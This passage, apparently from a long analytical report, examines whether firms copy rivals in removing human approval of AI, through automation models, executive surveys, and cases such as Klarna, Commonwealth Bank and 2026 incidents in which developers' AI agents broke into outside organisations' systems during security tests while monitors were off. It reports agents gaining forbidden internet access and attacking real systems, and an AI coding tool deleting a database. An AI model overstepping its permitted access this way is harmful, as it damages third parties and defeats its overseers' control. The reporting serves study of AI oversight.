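Such comparisons require many firms, because an estimate of the difference between two halves of a sample has about twice the standard error of an estimate for the whole. Researchers would need about 13,000 firms to measure a 1.8-point difference between two kinds of manager as precisely as Baumann and colleagues measured their overall effect.

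### Too much automation without copying

An industry can also automate too much when nobody is copying and no manager fears for their job. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which the cause is lost sales. Workers who lose their jobs to AI spend less, including at the firms that automated. Each firm keeps all of its savings on wages but bears only part of the lost sales, and its rivals bear the rest.

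Each of N identical firms chooses α, the share of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves s, the difference between a worker's wage and the cost of AI. It also reduces customers' spending across the industry by ℓ, of which the firm itself loses ℓ/N. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, at a rate k. Every firm then chooses

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

while the choice that would give all of them the highest profits is

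α = (s − ℓ) / k

If a worker costs 100 and AI costs 30 for the same task, s is 70. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products and replace 30% of any pay they lose, ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × 100, or 35. With seven firms and k at 100, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although they would all earn the most if each automated 35%. Automation adds about 1.6 to profit for each job the firm started with, compared with 6.1 if every firm automated 35%.

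A single firm that held back would only make things worse for itself. Each firm's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, so it is 65% whether they automate everything or nothing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a voluntary agreement would fail, because every firm would gain by breaking it. They favour a tax on each automated task equal to the loss the firm imposes on others. In this example, the tax would be 30 and would reduce automation to 35%.

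In this model, the firms in an industry can all automate 65% of their tasks at the same time and regret it without their managers having followed one another, though an observer might easily conclude that they had. Changing how boards judge managers would make no difference. The basic model also implies that telling a firm how many of its rivals use AI would not change its plans. The experiments found that it did, so lost sales can't be the whole explanation of how firms decide about AI.

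The size of the problem depends heavily on how much workers spend on the products of the industry that lays them off. Workers might plausibly spend half their income on the products of a large part of the economy, but not on those of a single trade. If office-supply wholesalers' workers spent 1% of their income on office supplies, the same calculation would give an excess of 0.6 percentage points instead of 30. A finance manager who replaces a clerk at one of these wholesalers can safely ignore the loss of the clerk's spending on office supplies.

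### Buying AI and removing the person

In the European experiments, "investing in AI" could mean anything from a writing-assistant subscription to an agent that pays suppliers by itself. As with the funds in Meng and Chen's model, spending more on AI does not necessarily mean less human review.

Most firms in the twelve countries used AI too little to have much human oversight of it to remove. At the end of 2025, 30% of them did not use AI, 32% used it very infrequently and only 9% used it significantly. When Baumann and colleagues asked users for their main reasons for using AI, improving core processes came first, at 28%, and reducing personnel costs came fourth, at 12%.

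A firm that buys AI could still end up removing the person who checks its work, even without pressure from rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Bastani and Cachon (2025), who found that as AI grows more reliable, motivating people to oversee it effectively becomes prohibitively expensive. For example, a clerk who checks payments might stop reading them. The finance manager will soon notice if one payment in 50 is wrong, but if only one in 5,000 is wrong, the clerk could go months without being caught. The manager would then have to offer a large reward for each error the clerk catches, or pay someone else to check the clerk.

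To learn whether managers copy each other in removing human checks, researchers would have to ask about the checks themselves. They could tell finance managers what share of similar firms let AI pay suppliers without anyone's approval. A year later, they could find out which managers still had someone approving payments and how many payments that person had stopped.

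## Companies letting AI act without human approval, 2024 to 2026

Commercial surveys have begun to include questions for managers about whether they could lose their jobs because of AI and whether a person still approves what it does. The European experiments left out both topics. The survey answers are more recent than most academic evidence but less reliable, because companies that sell AI products or advice paid for many of the surveys.

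### What chief executives fear

The Harris Poll surveyed 900 chief executives of large companies in eight countries in February 2026 for Dataiku, which sells software for building and controlling AI systems. According to Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026), 80% said their job would be at risk by the end of the year if AI failed, and 56% said their competitors had stronger AI strategies. (The headline figure is 78%, with no explanation for the difference.)

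An executive who fears for their job and thinks rivals are ahead has a good reason to copy those rivals. But an AI strategy can fail because the AI makes an expensive mistake, saves no money, or arrives too late to stop customers leaving for a competitor. A chief executive who says AI puts their job at risk may therefore have reason to hurry, if they fear being late, or to keep human approval, if they fear an expensive mistake.

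The previous year's question was narrower. Channel Post MEA's *Dataiku Survey* reports that 74% of chief executives thought they could lose their job within two years if they failed to deliver measurable business gains from AI. Dataiku presents the change from 74% to 80% as growing pressure, but the earlier survey covered only about 500 people in four countries. Neither figure measures how large the chief executives thought the risk was.

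Other answers in the 2026 survey suggest caution. 65% of respondents were more worried about investing too much in AI while suppliers compete and no clear leader has emerged, and 35% about investing too little. The share confident about using AI agents on a large scale fell from 41% to 31% in a year, although 83% planned to put agents into full use in 2026. About half required human approval for business-critical decisions. In a separate article, Dataiku describes another 34% figure as the share whose companies have people approve AI recommendations.

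The 56% who thought competitors had better strategies may not have been overly anxious. If every company compared itself accurately with a typical competitor, about half would conclude that they were behind.

Half of the 640 chief executives surveyed for Boston Consulting Group's (BCG) *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) said the stability of their own jobs depended on "getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026". The word "right" is as ambiguous as "failing". Both sponsors also benefit when chief executives are nervous, since BCG sells advice on AI strategy and Dataiku sells tools to control AI.

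BCG came closer to measuring motive by asking chief executives how they felt about investing in AI. In the United Kingdom, 26% said they felt pressured to act or risk falling behind, compared with 23% in the United States, 8% in Greater China and 3% in India. Confidence that AI would pay off was a more common answer everywhere. The chief executives who felt pressured may have been worried about losing customers rather than about their own reputations.

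A survey could test shared blame directly by describing the same AI failure to two randomly chosen groups of chief executives. One group would read that only their company had suffered it, and the other that most competitors had too. If shared blame matters to them, the first group should estimate a higher chance of losing their jobs.

### Boards that want to go faster

In March 2026, BCG surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 board members at companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Among the chief executives, 54% agreed and another 7% strongly agreed with the statement "My board is rushing AI transformation", according to BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026). People tend to agree with survey statements, so a neutral question might have produced a lower figure. Chief executives may also prefer to blame their boards for projects that are going badly.

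Their comments suggest where the pressure came from. Several complained that directors relied on headlines and marketing, and one wanted the board to be "more cautious and deliberate". Some board members wanted a chief executive who was "more bullish" about AI, but one warned chief executives against making rash decisions because they felt they were falling behind. A chief executive whose directors are keen on AI might go along with their beliefs, like Prendergast's subordinates, and remove a human check because the directors think competitors have done so, even if none has.

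Chief executives also thought that, on average, 35% of their performance evaluation depended on meeting targets for the return on AI, while board members put it at 27%. If boards are right about their own intentions, chief executives expect more punishment for a disappointing AI project than they would get, and it is the expected punishment that affects their decisions. But BCG doesn't say that the two groups came from the same companies, so the boards in the survey may put less weight on AI returns than the ones these chief executives work for.

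BCG also argues that ignorance contributes to boards' fear of missing out, because directors who were unsure of their knowledge of AI were more likely to think their company was moving too slowly. The evidence looks very thin. Only 2% of the 274 directors described their knowledge as "uncertain", so if BCG's chart of "uncertain" directors uses the same category, it covers about five people.

Managers below the chief executive also worry about their jobs. ABA Journal's *Company execs who don't deliver on AI may face job risks* reports that 74% of chief information officers in another Dataiku survey thought their jobs would be at risk without measurable gains from AI. Nearly all of them briefed their boards on AI performance, almost half of them monthly. These boards may therefore know a good deal about their own company's AI, but not necessarily about AI at other companies.

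### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, was an early and very public example of replacing people with AI. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. The assistant handled tasks such as refunds, returns and disputes. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and estimated that it would increase profits by $40 million that year.

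Staff did not approve each answer, but a customer could ask for a person. This is closest to approval of exceptions, except that the customer decides what counts as one. It works for unhelpful answers, which the customer will notice, but less well for wrong answers that sound right.

Klarna's figure of 700 jobs is hard to check. It implies that each human agent would have handled about 150 chats per working day. Klarna also said that customers used to need 11 minutes to resolve a problem, so each agent would have had about 27 hours of chat per day. An agent could manage this only by handling three or four customers at once. That's possible in a chat service, but assuming a different number of customers at once would have produced a very different number of jobs.

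Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's co-founder and chief executive, told Bloomberg in December 2024 that AI could already do all the jobs people do, and that Klarna had stopped hiring about a year earlier. TechCrunch then found that the company was still advertising jobs. Klarna said it was filling essential roles.

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna would recruit people for customer service again, so that customers could always reach a person. He said that cost had been too important in organising the service, which had lowered its quality. The company had claimed in 2024 that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. Both statements could be true if the assistant answered the many simple questions well and the few difficult ones badly.

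Klarna made it easier to reach a person but kept its AI assistant and gave AI more of the work, though many news reports treated the change as a retreat from AI. The trial of the new working arrangement began with just two people, and in late 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

Klarna does not seem to have been copying its rivals. Siemiatkowski said he had wanted it to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", so he was trying to be first. He also had reasons to publicise the savings, because investors had cut Klarna's valuation from about $46 billion in 2021 to under $7 billion in 2022 and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. As a founder with a large shareholding, he probably had less to fear from his board than a hired manager would. The case fits the prediction that the first company to remove people needs some motive other than shared blame.

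Despite the lower quality, Siemiatkowski was still chief executive when Klarna listed on the New York Stock Exchange in September 2025. Much of the harm from the original decision would have fallen on customer service agents who worked for outside contractors, so their departures don't appear in Klarna's own staff numbers.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told 45 customer service staff that their jobs were redundant. It had introduced an AI voice bot to answer calls, and said the bot had reduced the number reaching staff by 2,000 a week. Staff still took the calls the bot could not resolve.

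The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It said that its assessment had not adequately considered all relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant. The 45 employees could stay in their jobs, move to another role or leave.

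The bank should have seen that its own figure, a reduction of 2,000 calls a week, could hardly justify cutting 45 jobs. The reduction is about nine calls per working day for each job. If a full-time employee can take 40 calls a day, the bot had saved the work of ten people. The bank may have expected the bot to improve, or had other savings in mind that it did not publish.

The bank justified the cuts by its own workload, not by what other banks were doing. It may still have been copying them, because a manager who was following competitors would probably also give the board a business case. To find out, we would need to know whether the managers had seen the overtime figures before they decided, and what they told the board about other banks.

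This error became public because the affected staff knew how busy the phones were and had a union. If a finance manager wrongly dismissed the only clerk who checks payments, the mistake would not be corrected this way, because nobody else would know what the clerk used to catch. Companies may therefore have made many similar mistakes that never appeared in the news.

No executive is known to have lost a job over the 45 redundancies. The mistake, like Klarna's, cost little to reverse and caused customers no dramatic loss. The two cases suggest that leaders can keep their jobs after a small automation failure even if their peers did not make the same mistake, but they provide little evidence about large failures.

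### Surveys of unreviewed changes

The technology news site VentureBeat asked companies a question much closer to the finance manager's. When an AI agent rewrites part of the software behind a company's website, automated tests check the new version, and an engineer normally approves it before it goes live. VentureBeat asked whether companies let some changes like this go live based on the test results alone, or were preparing to within a year.

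*The agent evaluation gap* (VentureBeat, 2026) gives the June results. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) gives the August results and compares them with July's. *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (Renascence, 2026), a consultancy's summary, gives the size of the July sample.

| Survey in 2026 | Respondents | Already allowed some unreviewed changes | Preparing to allow them | Total |
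|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | 34% | 33% | 66% |
| July | 108 | – | – | 75% |
| August | 140 | 32% | 24% | 56% |

The July and August percentages cover only companies that use autonomous agents, which were about 118 of the 140 respondents in August. The share of these companies that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

Chance alone would rarely produce a fall of 19 points in samples of this size. The increase in respondents with the final say on buying AI, from 44% in July to 53% in August, doesn't explain the fall either. In July these buyers were keener than others on unreviewed changes, so having more of them should have raised the total slightly. Among these buyers, the share fell from 88% to 61%.

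We can't tell from the July and August surveys whether any company changed its mind, because they used separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part. Plumb therefore goes too far in concluding that there was a meaningful shift within the surveyed organisations. VentureBeat may also have reached different kinds of company in August, since the share using OpenAI's own tools for testing AI rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys, and companies seldom change their tools that quickly.

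The June survey makes the reversal look smaller. If its 66% also covers only companies with agents, the share fell ten points between June and August, which could plausibly be due to chance. If it covers all respondents, the comparable August figure is 47%, and the fall is again 19 points.

The share of companies that already allowed unreviewed changes hardly moved between June and August, while the share preparing to allow them fell by about nine points. As far as these figures can be trusted, companies were postponing plans to remove human approval rather than restoring it. Postponing is much easier, since nobody has to admit a mistake or hire anyone. We would also expect this from the tipping example, where managers had little reason to restore a check their peers had also removed.

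A company counts as allowing unreviewed changes even if it allows them only for a few low-risk agents. For example, a wholesaler would count if it let an agent correct spelling mistakes on its website without approval but had a clerk approve every payment.

Keeping the approval step may also achieve little if the person approving an action does not understand what it will do. The Tech Trenches newsletter article *AI's Announcement Problem* describes how Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online community for data specialists, approved a command that an AI coding tool had proposed. He had full authority to approve it and thought it would remove duplicate systems, but it deleted a database with two and a half years of students' work. Amazon's support staff took a day to recover the data.

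### Did companies change direction together?

If the fall in August was real, many companies became more cautious at about the same time, perhaps because they had all seen the same news. Plumb points out that the survey came before Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, called in September for slower development of the most powerful AI. But it came after the first reports that AI developers' own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Those reports could have made any manager hesitate, whatever competitors were doing.

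The companies' own experience with AI is another possible cause. In August, 61% of respondents whose companies test AI before release said that in the previous year at least one agent or feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. The figure was about 50% in June and July, though possibly for a different group of companies. A manager who keeps the human check because of such a failure is responding to evidence.

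The July survey seemed to show the reverse. Renascence reports that companies that had already suffered such a failure were moving faster than the others to remove human approval. According to its headline, 85% of these companies were moving to remove it. If this figure is comparable with the 75% for all companies with agents, about 65% of the rest were doing so.

This could be a sign of recklessness, but companies that use agents heavily will have both more failures and more plans for agents. Suppose half of all companies are heavy users, and 80% of them have had a failure, compared with 20% of light users. Suppose also that 95% of heavy users and 55% of light users plan to remove human approval, whether or not they have had a failure. Then 87% of the companies with a failure plan to remove approval, compared with 63% of the rest, even though no failure has changed anyone's plans. To measure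 the effect of a failure, VentureBeat would have to survey the same companies before and after it.

Amazon may have restored a human check on its own. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, the company told its engineers in March 2026, five days after a six-hour outage of its shopping site, that junior and mid-level developers needed a senior colleague's approval for every code change made with AI. The newsletter says an internal briefing had linked AI-assisted changes to serious incidents. If the account is accurate, Amazon, unlike the banks in Rajan's study, did not wait for competitors to admit similar problems, and its managers had little room to wait because customers could see the outage.

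Companies in BCG's January survey, however, expected to roughly double the share of revenue they spend on AI, to about 1.7% in 2026, and only 6% planned to cut back if the spending produced no financial benefit within a year. A manager can follow competitors by spending more on AI without letting it act alone, the decision that carries the most personal risk. Such a manager would look modern to the board and could still point to a human approver if something went wrong.

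### Announced and actual automation

Estimates of how common unsupervised AI is depend on who asks. In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders for two companies that sell automation and cloud services. Fortune (2025) reports that 43% trusted AI agents with only limited or routine tasks and 39% restricted them to supervised or less important work.

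A year later, by contrast, Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) reported that 59.5% of 200 leaders at large North American companies said they were already running agents autonomously in live systems. In VentureBeat's survey of the same month, only 27% of all respondents allowed any changes without review. The gap may partly reflect the companies' size and partly the word "autonomously", which could describe an agent that works alone until an engineer approves the result. Caylent also makes its money by setting up such systems. Its 98% figure is the share of leaders who named some condition under which they would let an agent act alone, and that condition could be as strict as a perfect record.

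The most recent figures come from a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, reported in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026). Over half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% saw a gap in how their companies approve and control it. The question was different from VentureBeat's, so the answers can't show whether the caution seen in August lasted.

Survey answers carry no legal risk, but companies that exaggerate their use of AI to investors can get into trouble with the US securities regulator. Many seem to do it anyway. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, ranked companies against their peers by how much they wrote or talked about their existing investments in AI, and then by the share of their employees with AI skills. The two rankings were almost unrelated.

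Ju then tested whether competition widened the gap between how much companies talked about AI and how many AI specialists they employed. Both were higher at companies whose rivals spent heavily on research, but talk increased more. To check that the rivals' spending was the cause, Ju used tax credits that had encouraged research by companies in other states, and found the same effect. The effect was fairly small, since a large increase in competitive pressure (one standard deviation) widened the gap between the two rankings by about 0.8 of a place on a ten-place scale.

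Counting AI specialists is a weak way to measure automation without human approval. A wholesaler that buys an AI payments agent from a supplier and dismisses its clerks may employ no AI specialists. In Ju's data, it would look like a company that only talks about AI, even though it had removed all human approval.

Regulators have found clearer cases of people doing work that a company had attributed to AI. Presto Automation sold restaurants a system that took spoken orders at drive-through windows. In January 2025, the US securities regulator found that Presto had claimed the system removed the need for people to take orders, when the vast majority of orders needed human help, but it did not fine the company. Three months later, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. They allege that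 workers in the Philippines completed purchases by hand and that the app's automation rate was effectively zero.

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, Ben sees what Anna actually did, but a real finance manager deciding whether to copy a rival may see only a press release announcing that the rival's payments now run without people. If the rival still has contractors checking them, a manager who dismisses the clerk will be the first in the industry to remove the human check. After a large theft, the rival would have good reason to tell investors about its contractors, and the manager would have no one to share the blame with.

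## AI developers whose agents broke into outside systems in summer 2026

The companies that develop AI also decide how closely people should watch it. In summer 2026, four of them acknowledged within about two months that their models had entered other organisations' computers during security tests. Those reports may be part of why business users retreated from unreviewed agents that August.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that versions of its Claude model had entered the systems of three organisations. Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed on 18 September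 that its Gemini model had broken into the systems of three companies, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

### A mistake that several developers made

OpenAI, whose models attacked Hugging Face in July, was the first developer to be exposed, but Anthropic's earliest incident was in April and Google's were in May.

Anthropic, Meta and Google had all used the same outside testing company, Irregular, and in each case someone had left internet access open by mistake. This is the fault at a common supplier that was missing from the robotaxi crashes. A board that compared results could blame much of such a failure on Irregular. It couldn't do this for the attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own test environment. (Sabin reports that OpenAI had other incidents that did involve Irregular.)

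The developers had still chosen how closely to watch the tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran automated monitors on much of its other work but not on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic also says that watching its test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

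Both companies had a good reason to turn off some safeguards, since they wanted to measure everything the models could do, but that doesn't explain why nobody was watching. Anthropic's explanation is that a test with only fictional targets may appear low-risk. Scharfstein and Stein assumed that able managers make this kind of mistake together. But there is no sign that either company watched its tests less closely because the other did. If both thought their test environments were sealed, they could have made the same choice independently.

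### Inquiries into OpenAI alone

Within three days of OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted more details from the company. Government scrutiny followed. On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent 16 questions to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that Hawley called it "reckless" for OpenAI to have continued testing after detecting rogue behaviour. An Australian hearing also concerned OpenAI. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued the company, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the lawsuit's claims.

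| Developer | How the break-in became public | Time from learning of it to admitting it | Government action against this developer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face had reported the attack five days earlier | One day | Senate inquiry, Australian hearing, California lawsuit |
| Anthropic | Its own review | Six days | None known |
| Meta | Press report | About a week | None known |
| Google | Press report | About seven weeks | None known |

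The times for Meta and Google are counted from late July, when Irregular says it told the developers, on the assumption that both learned of their incidents then. OpenAI's one day is counted from when it found the link between its models and the attack.

OpenAI's failure was also by far the most serious, which may be enough to explain the difference. METR, an AI research organisation, found that more than 1,200 AI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack (summarised in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*). Anthropic found that six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed had led to break-ins, or one in 23,501.

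OpenAI had missed warnings too. One of its teams noticed models gaining forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand how serious it was. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Even if a board made full allowance for what other developers had suffered, it would still have all of this to explain.

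The number of incidents is a less reliable measure of severity. California's attorney general says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. But OpenAI had spent months looking for such cases, and a developer that looks harder will find more. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations, and the two it reached hadn't noticed anything. These incidents might never have been discovered if Anthropic had not reviewed its tests, so a leader who fears comparison with rivals has a reason not to look for them.

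Timing provides a better test of shared blame. Hawley wrote to Altman after Anthropic and Meta had admitted their break-ins, and California sued OpenAI after all four developers had admitted theirs, so having peers with similar problems didn't spare the company. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, made the finance manager's excuse on its behalf, objecting that the lawsuit singled OpenAI out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". OpenAI had also said in August that the risks extended beyond itself and needed the whole industry's attention. Neither argument had ended the inquiries by mid-November.

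### How the others presented their failures

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google were more alike, so comparing them partly controls for severity. If each further case made the failure seem more normal, Meta and Google should have faced a milder reaction than Anthropic.

Press coverage partly supports this. A Fortune article, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026), already introduced Anthropic as the second major developer that month with such a story. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, began his post on Meta, *6th August 2026*, with "Stop me if you've heard this one before". When Google followed, Willison (2026) joked that Gemini had "finally caught up on Felony Bench", as if breaking into companies were a standard test for AI models.

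Reporters criticised Google for its silence. The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* adds that Google "kept it quiet for months". Google told the *Wall Street Journal* that the incidents had caused no harm and did not warrant disclosure, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). No regulator is known to have punished Google, although Cruise had been punished heavily for telling regulators too little.

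Grenadier and colleagues' model predicts that managers will admit failures when others are admitting theirs. Early August was an ideal time for Google to do so, because it would have been the third or fourth developer in three weeks to admit the same problem, with the same supplier to blame. It waited until a newspaper asked. Its leaders may have thought the story would never come out, in which case staying silent was safer than admitting even a widely shared failure.

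Meta's response comes closest to the prediction. The company confirmed its incident after a press report. In the statement Willison quotes, it blamed Irregular and compared the incident with those at other companies. Huo (2026) called the statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed how its own incidents differed, starting with the fact that it had found them itself. It also said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A company that wanted to hide among its peers would not have drawn attention to these differences. Anthropic was inviting readers to judge it relative to OpenAI, and it could expect to compare well.

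Two actions targeted several companies, but neither is good evidence of how governments treat a shared failure. In September an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide investigation. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the break-ins can't have been its original cause.

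The other action was a private lawsuit. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian trade report, says the campaign group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX shortly before California did. The defendants included SpaceX, which was not one of the four, but not Meta, which had admitted a break-in. The plaintiffs wanted a halt to further AI development, which was much harsher than anything Hawley had asked for. It's easier to argue that a whole industry needs restraining when many of its companies fail in the same way.

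### Investors and employees

OpenAI says that its response to the attack came at "significant cost" and delayed its research, but investors apparently did not lose confidence. In late September, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, 2026). OpenAI had released a more capable model in the meantime, so the valuation it sought might have been even higher without the break-in.

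No senior executive at any of the four developers is known to have lost their job over the break-ins. Two senior people left OpenAI in the following months, but neither departure looks like a punishment. Its data centre chief left around the start of September, after the company divided his job among three other executives, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. 72news.ru's *OpenAI лишилась руководителя по прозрачности систем безопасности* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who was responsible for openness about the safety of OpenAI's systems, resigned in October, but it gives no reason.

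The people who did lose their jobs worked on safety. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the end of September. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company.

OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, without giving details, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which had been part of his job. Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove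 it. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence.

The driver in the car suffered most at Uber, and the executives who dealt with regulators suffered most at Cruise. If the three researchers are right, OpenAI punished people who had helped outsiders understand a failure that those people hadn't caused. Even if the researchers are wrong, the dismissals could make their former colleagues more careful about what they tell an auditor. The three wrote in a letter of 8 October that such dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

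### Pauses after the break-ins

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure and on the same day it found signs of trouble in its own records. It says it began its review because of what OpenAI had reported. In one sense it was following a peer, since it learned from OpenAI where to look, but its own evidence gave it a reason to act. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic adds that it also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

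OpenAI paused part of the training of models it planned to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. The partial pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI paused training again in late September after its agents behaved unpredictably on US government websites. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, a Russian report based on Associated Press reporting, calls this the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI also cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it didn't meet the company's safety requirements, according to ynet's *אחרי פרשות סוכני ה-AI*, an Israeli report.

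Each of these pauses followed a problem at the company that paused, so copying isn't needed to explain them. The banks in Rajan's study put off admitting bad loans until other banks did, but OpenAI announced what had happened without other developers doing the same. It could hardly have waited, since Hugging Face had already reported the attack.

OpenAI also restored some human oversight. Its monitors now alert researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, the person who responds is expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. But OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically, so the human check may be temporary, even though the company introduced it after automation failed.

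### Offers to slow down together

The pauses were separate decisions, but in September some leaders proposed slowing down together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that the break-ins prompted his call for an industry-wide slowdown, and that Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. Employees of AI companies signed a letter with a similar title, *Pacing the Frontier*. A joint letter protects its signers because an employer can dismiss one critic more easily than many.

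Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Neither company promised to slow down unilaterally. Within weeks, the three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise and said they feared their dismissals would become an excuse for limiting METR's access.

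A company might accept outside evaluators immediately but slow down only if its rivals do too. Suppose a long pause is worth 2 to a developer because it prevents accidents, but costs it 3 in lost customers if rivals carry on and 1 if they also pause. No developer will then pause first, although all would gain by pausing together. Outside evaluators cost much less, so a company can admit them whatever its rivals do.

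Career concerns could produce the same numbers. Even if the company lost nothing by pausing, its chief executive might expect a personal penalty of 3 for falling behind alone and 1 for pausing when everyone else did. The offers to slow down together are therefore equally good evidence for competitive pressure and for fear of standing out.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, before any of the break-ins became public. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

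Anthropic made its decision to pause depend on its lead, which fits competitive pressure better than a wish to avoid standing out. A company that feared losing customers could pause alone if it was far enough ahead, while a chief executive who mainly wanted to avoid standing out would pause whenever rivals did, regardless of the company's lead. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a chief executive with a large lead would also have less explaining to do after a pause. The pauses of that summer don't contradict the policy, since they covered only some tests and training, not development as a whole.

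Amodei's essay is consistent with this policy. If Anthropic would lose too much by stopping while its rivals continue, the obvious remedy is for them to stop too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, gave a less flattering account when he resigned from Anthropic in September. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports his view that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. Like Amodei, he described competition between companies rather than executives' fears for their jobs.

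Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not join the others. He implied on 15 September that the industry had no need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He could disagree with little risk to his job, since he controls most of Meta's shareholder votes and his board can't easily remove him. But Musk also has firm control of his AI company, and he endorsed Amodei's call. Job security may make it safer for chief executives to dissent without giving them more reason to do so.

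Two weeks later, Meta joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI in signing an accord at the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Meta could sign without changing its position because the accord doesn't require anyone to slow down.

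The accord may still protect chief executives from blame after the next failure. If all six companies hire an auditor and set up a committee, doing so will become industry custom, and a chief executive whose models cause harm will be able to say the company did what its peers did.

### Whose interests the leaders were protecting

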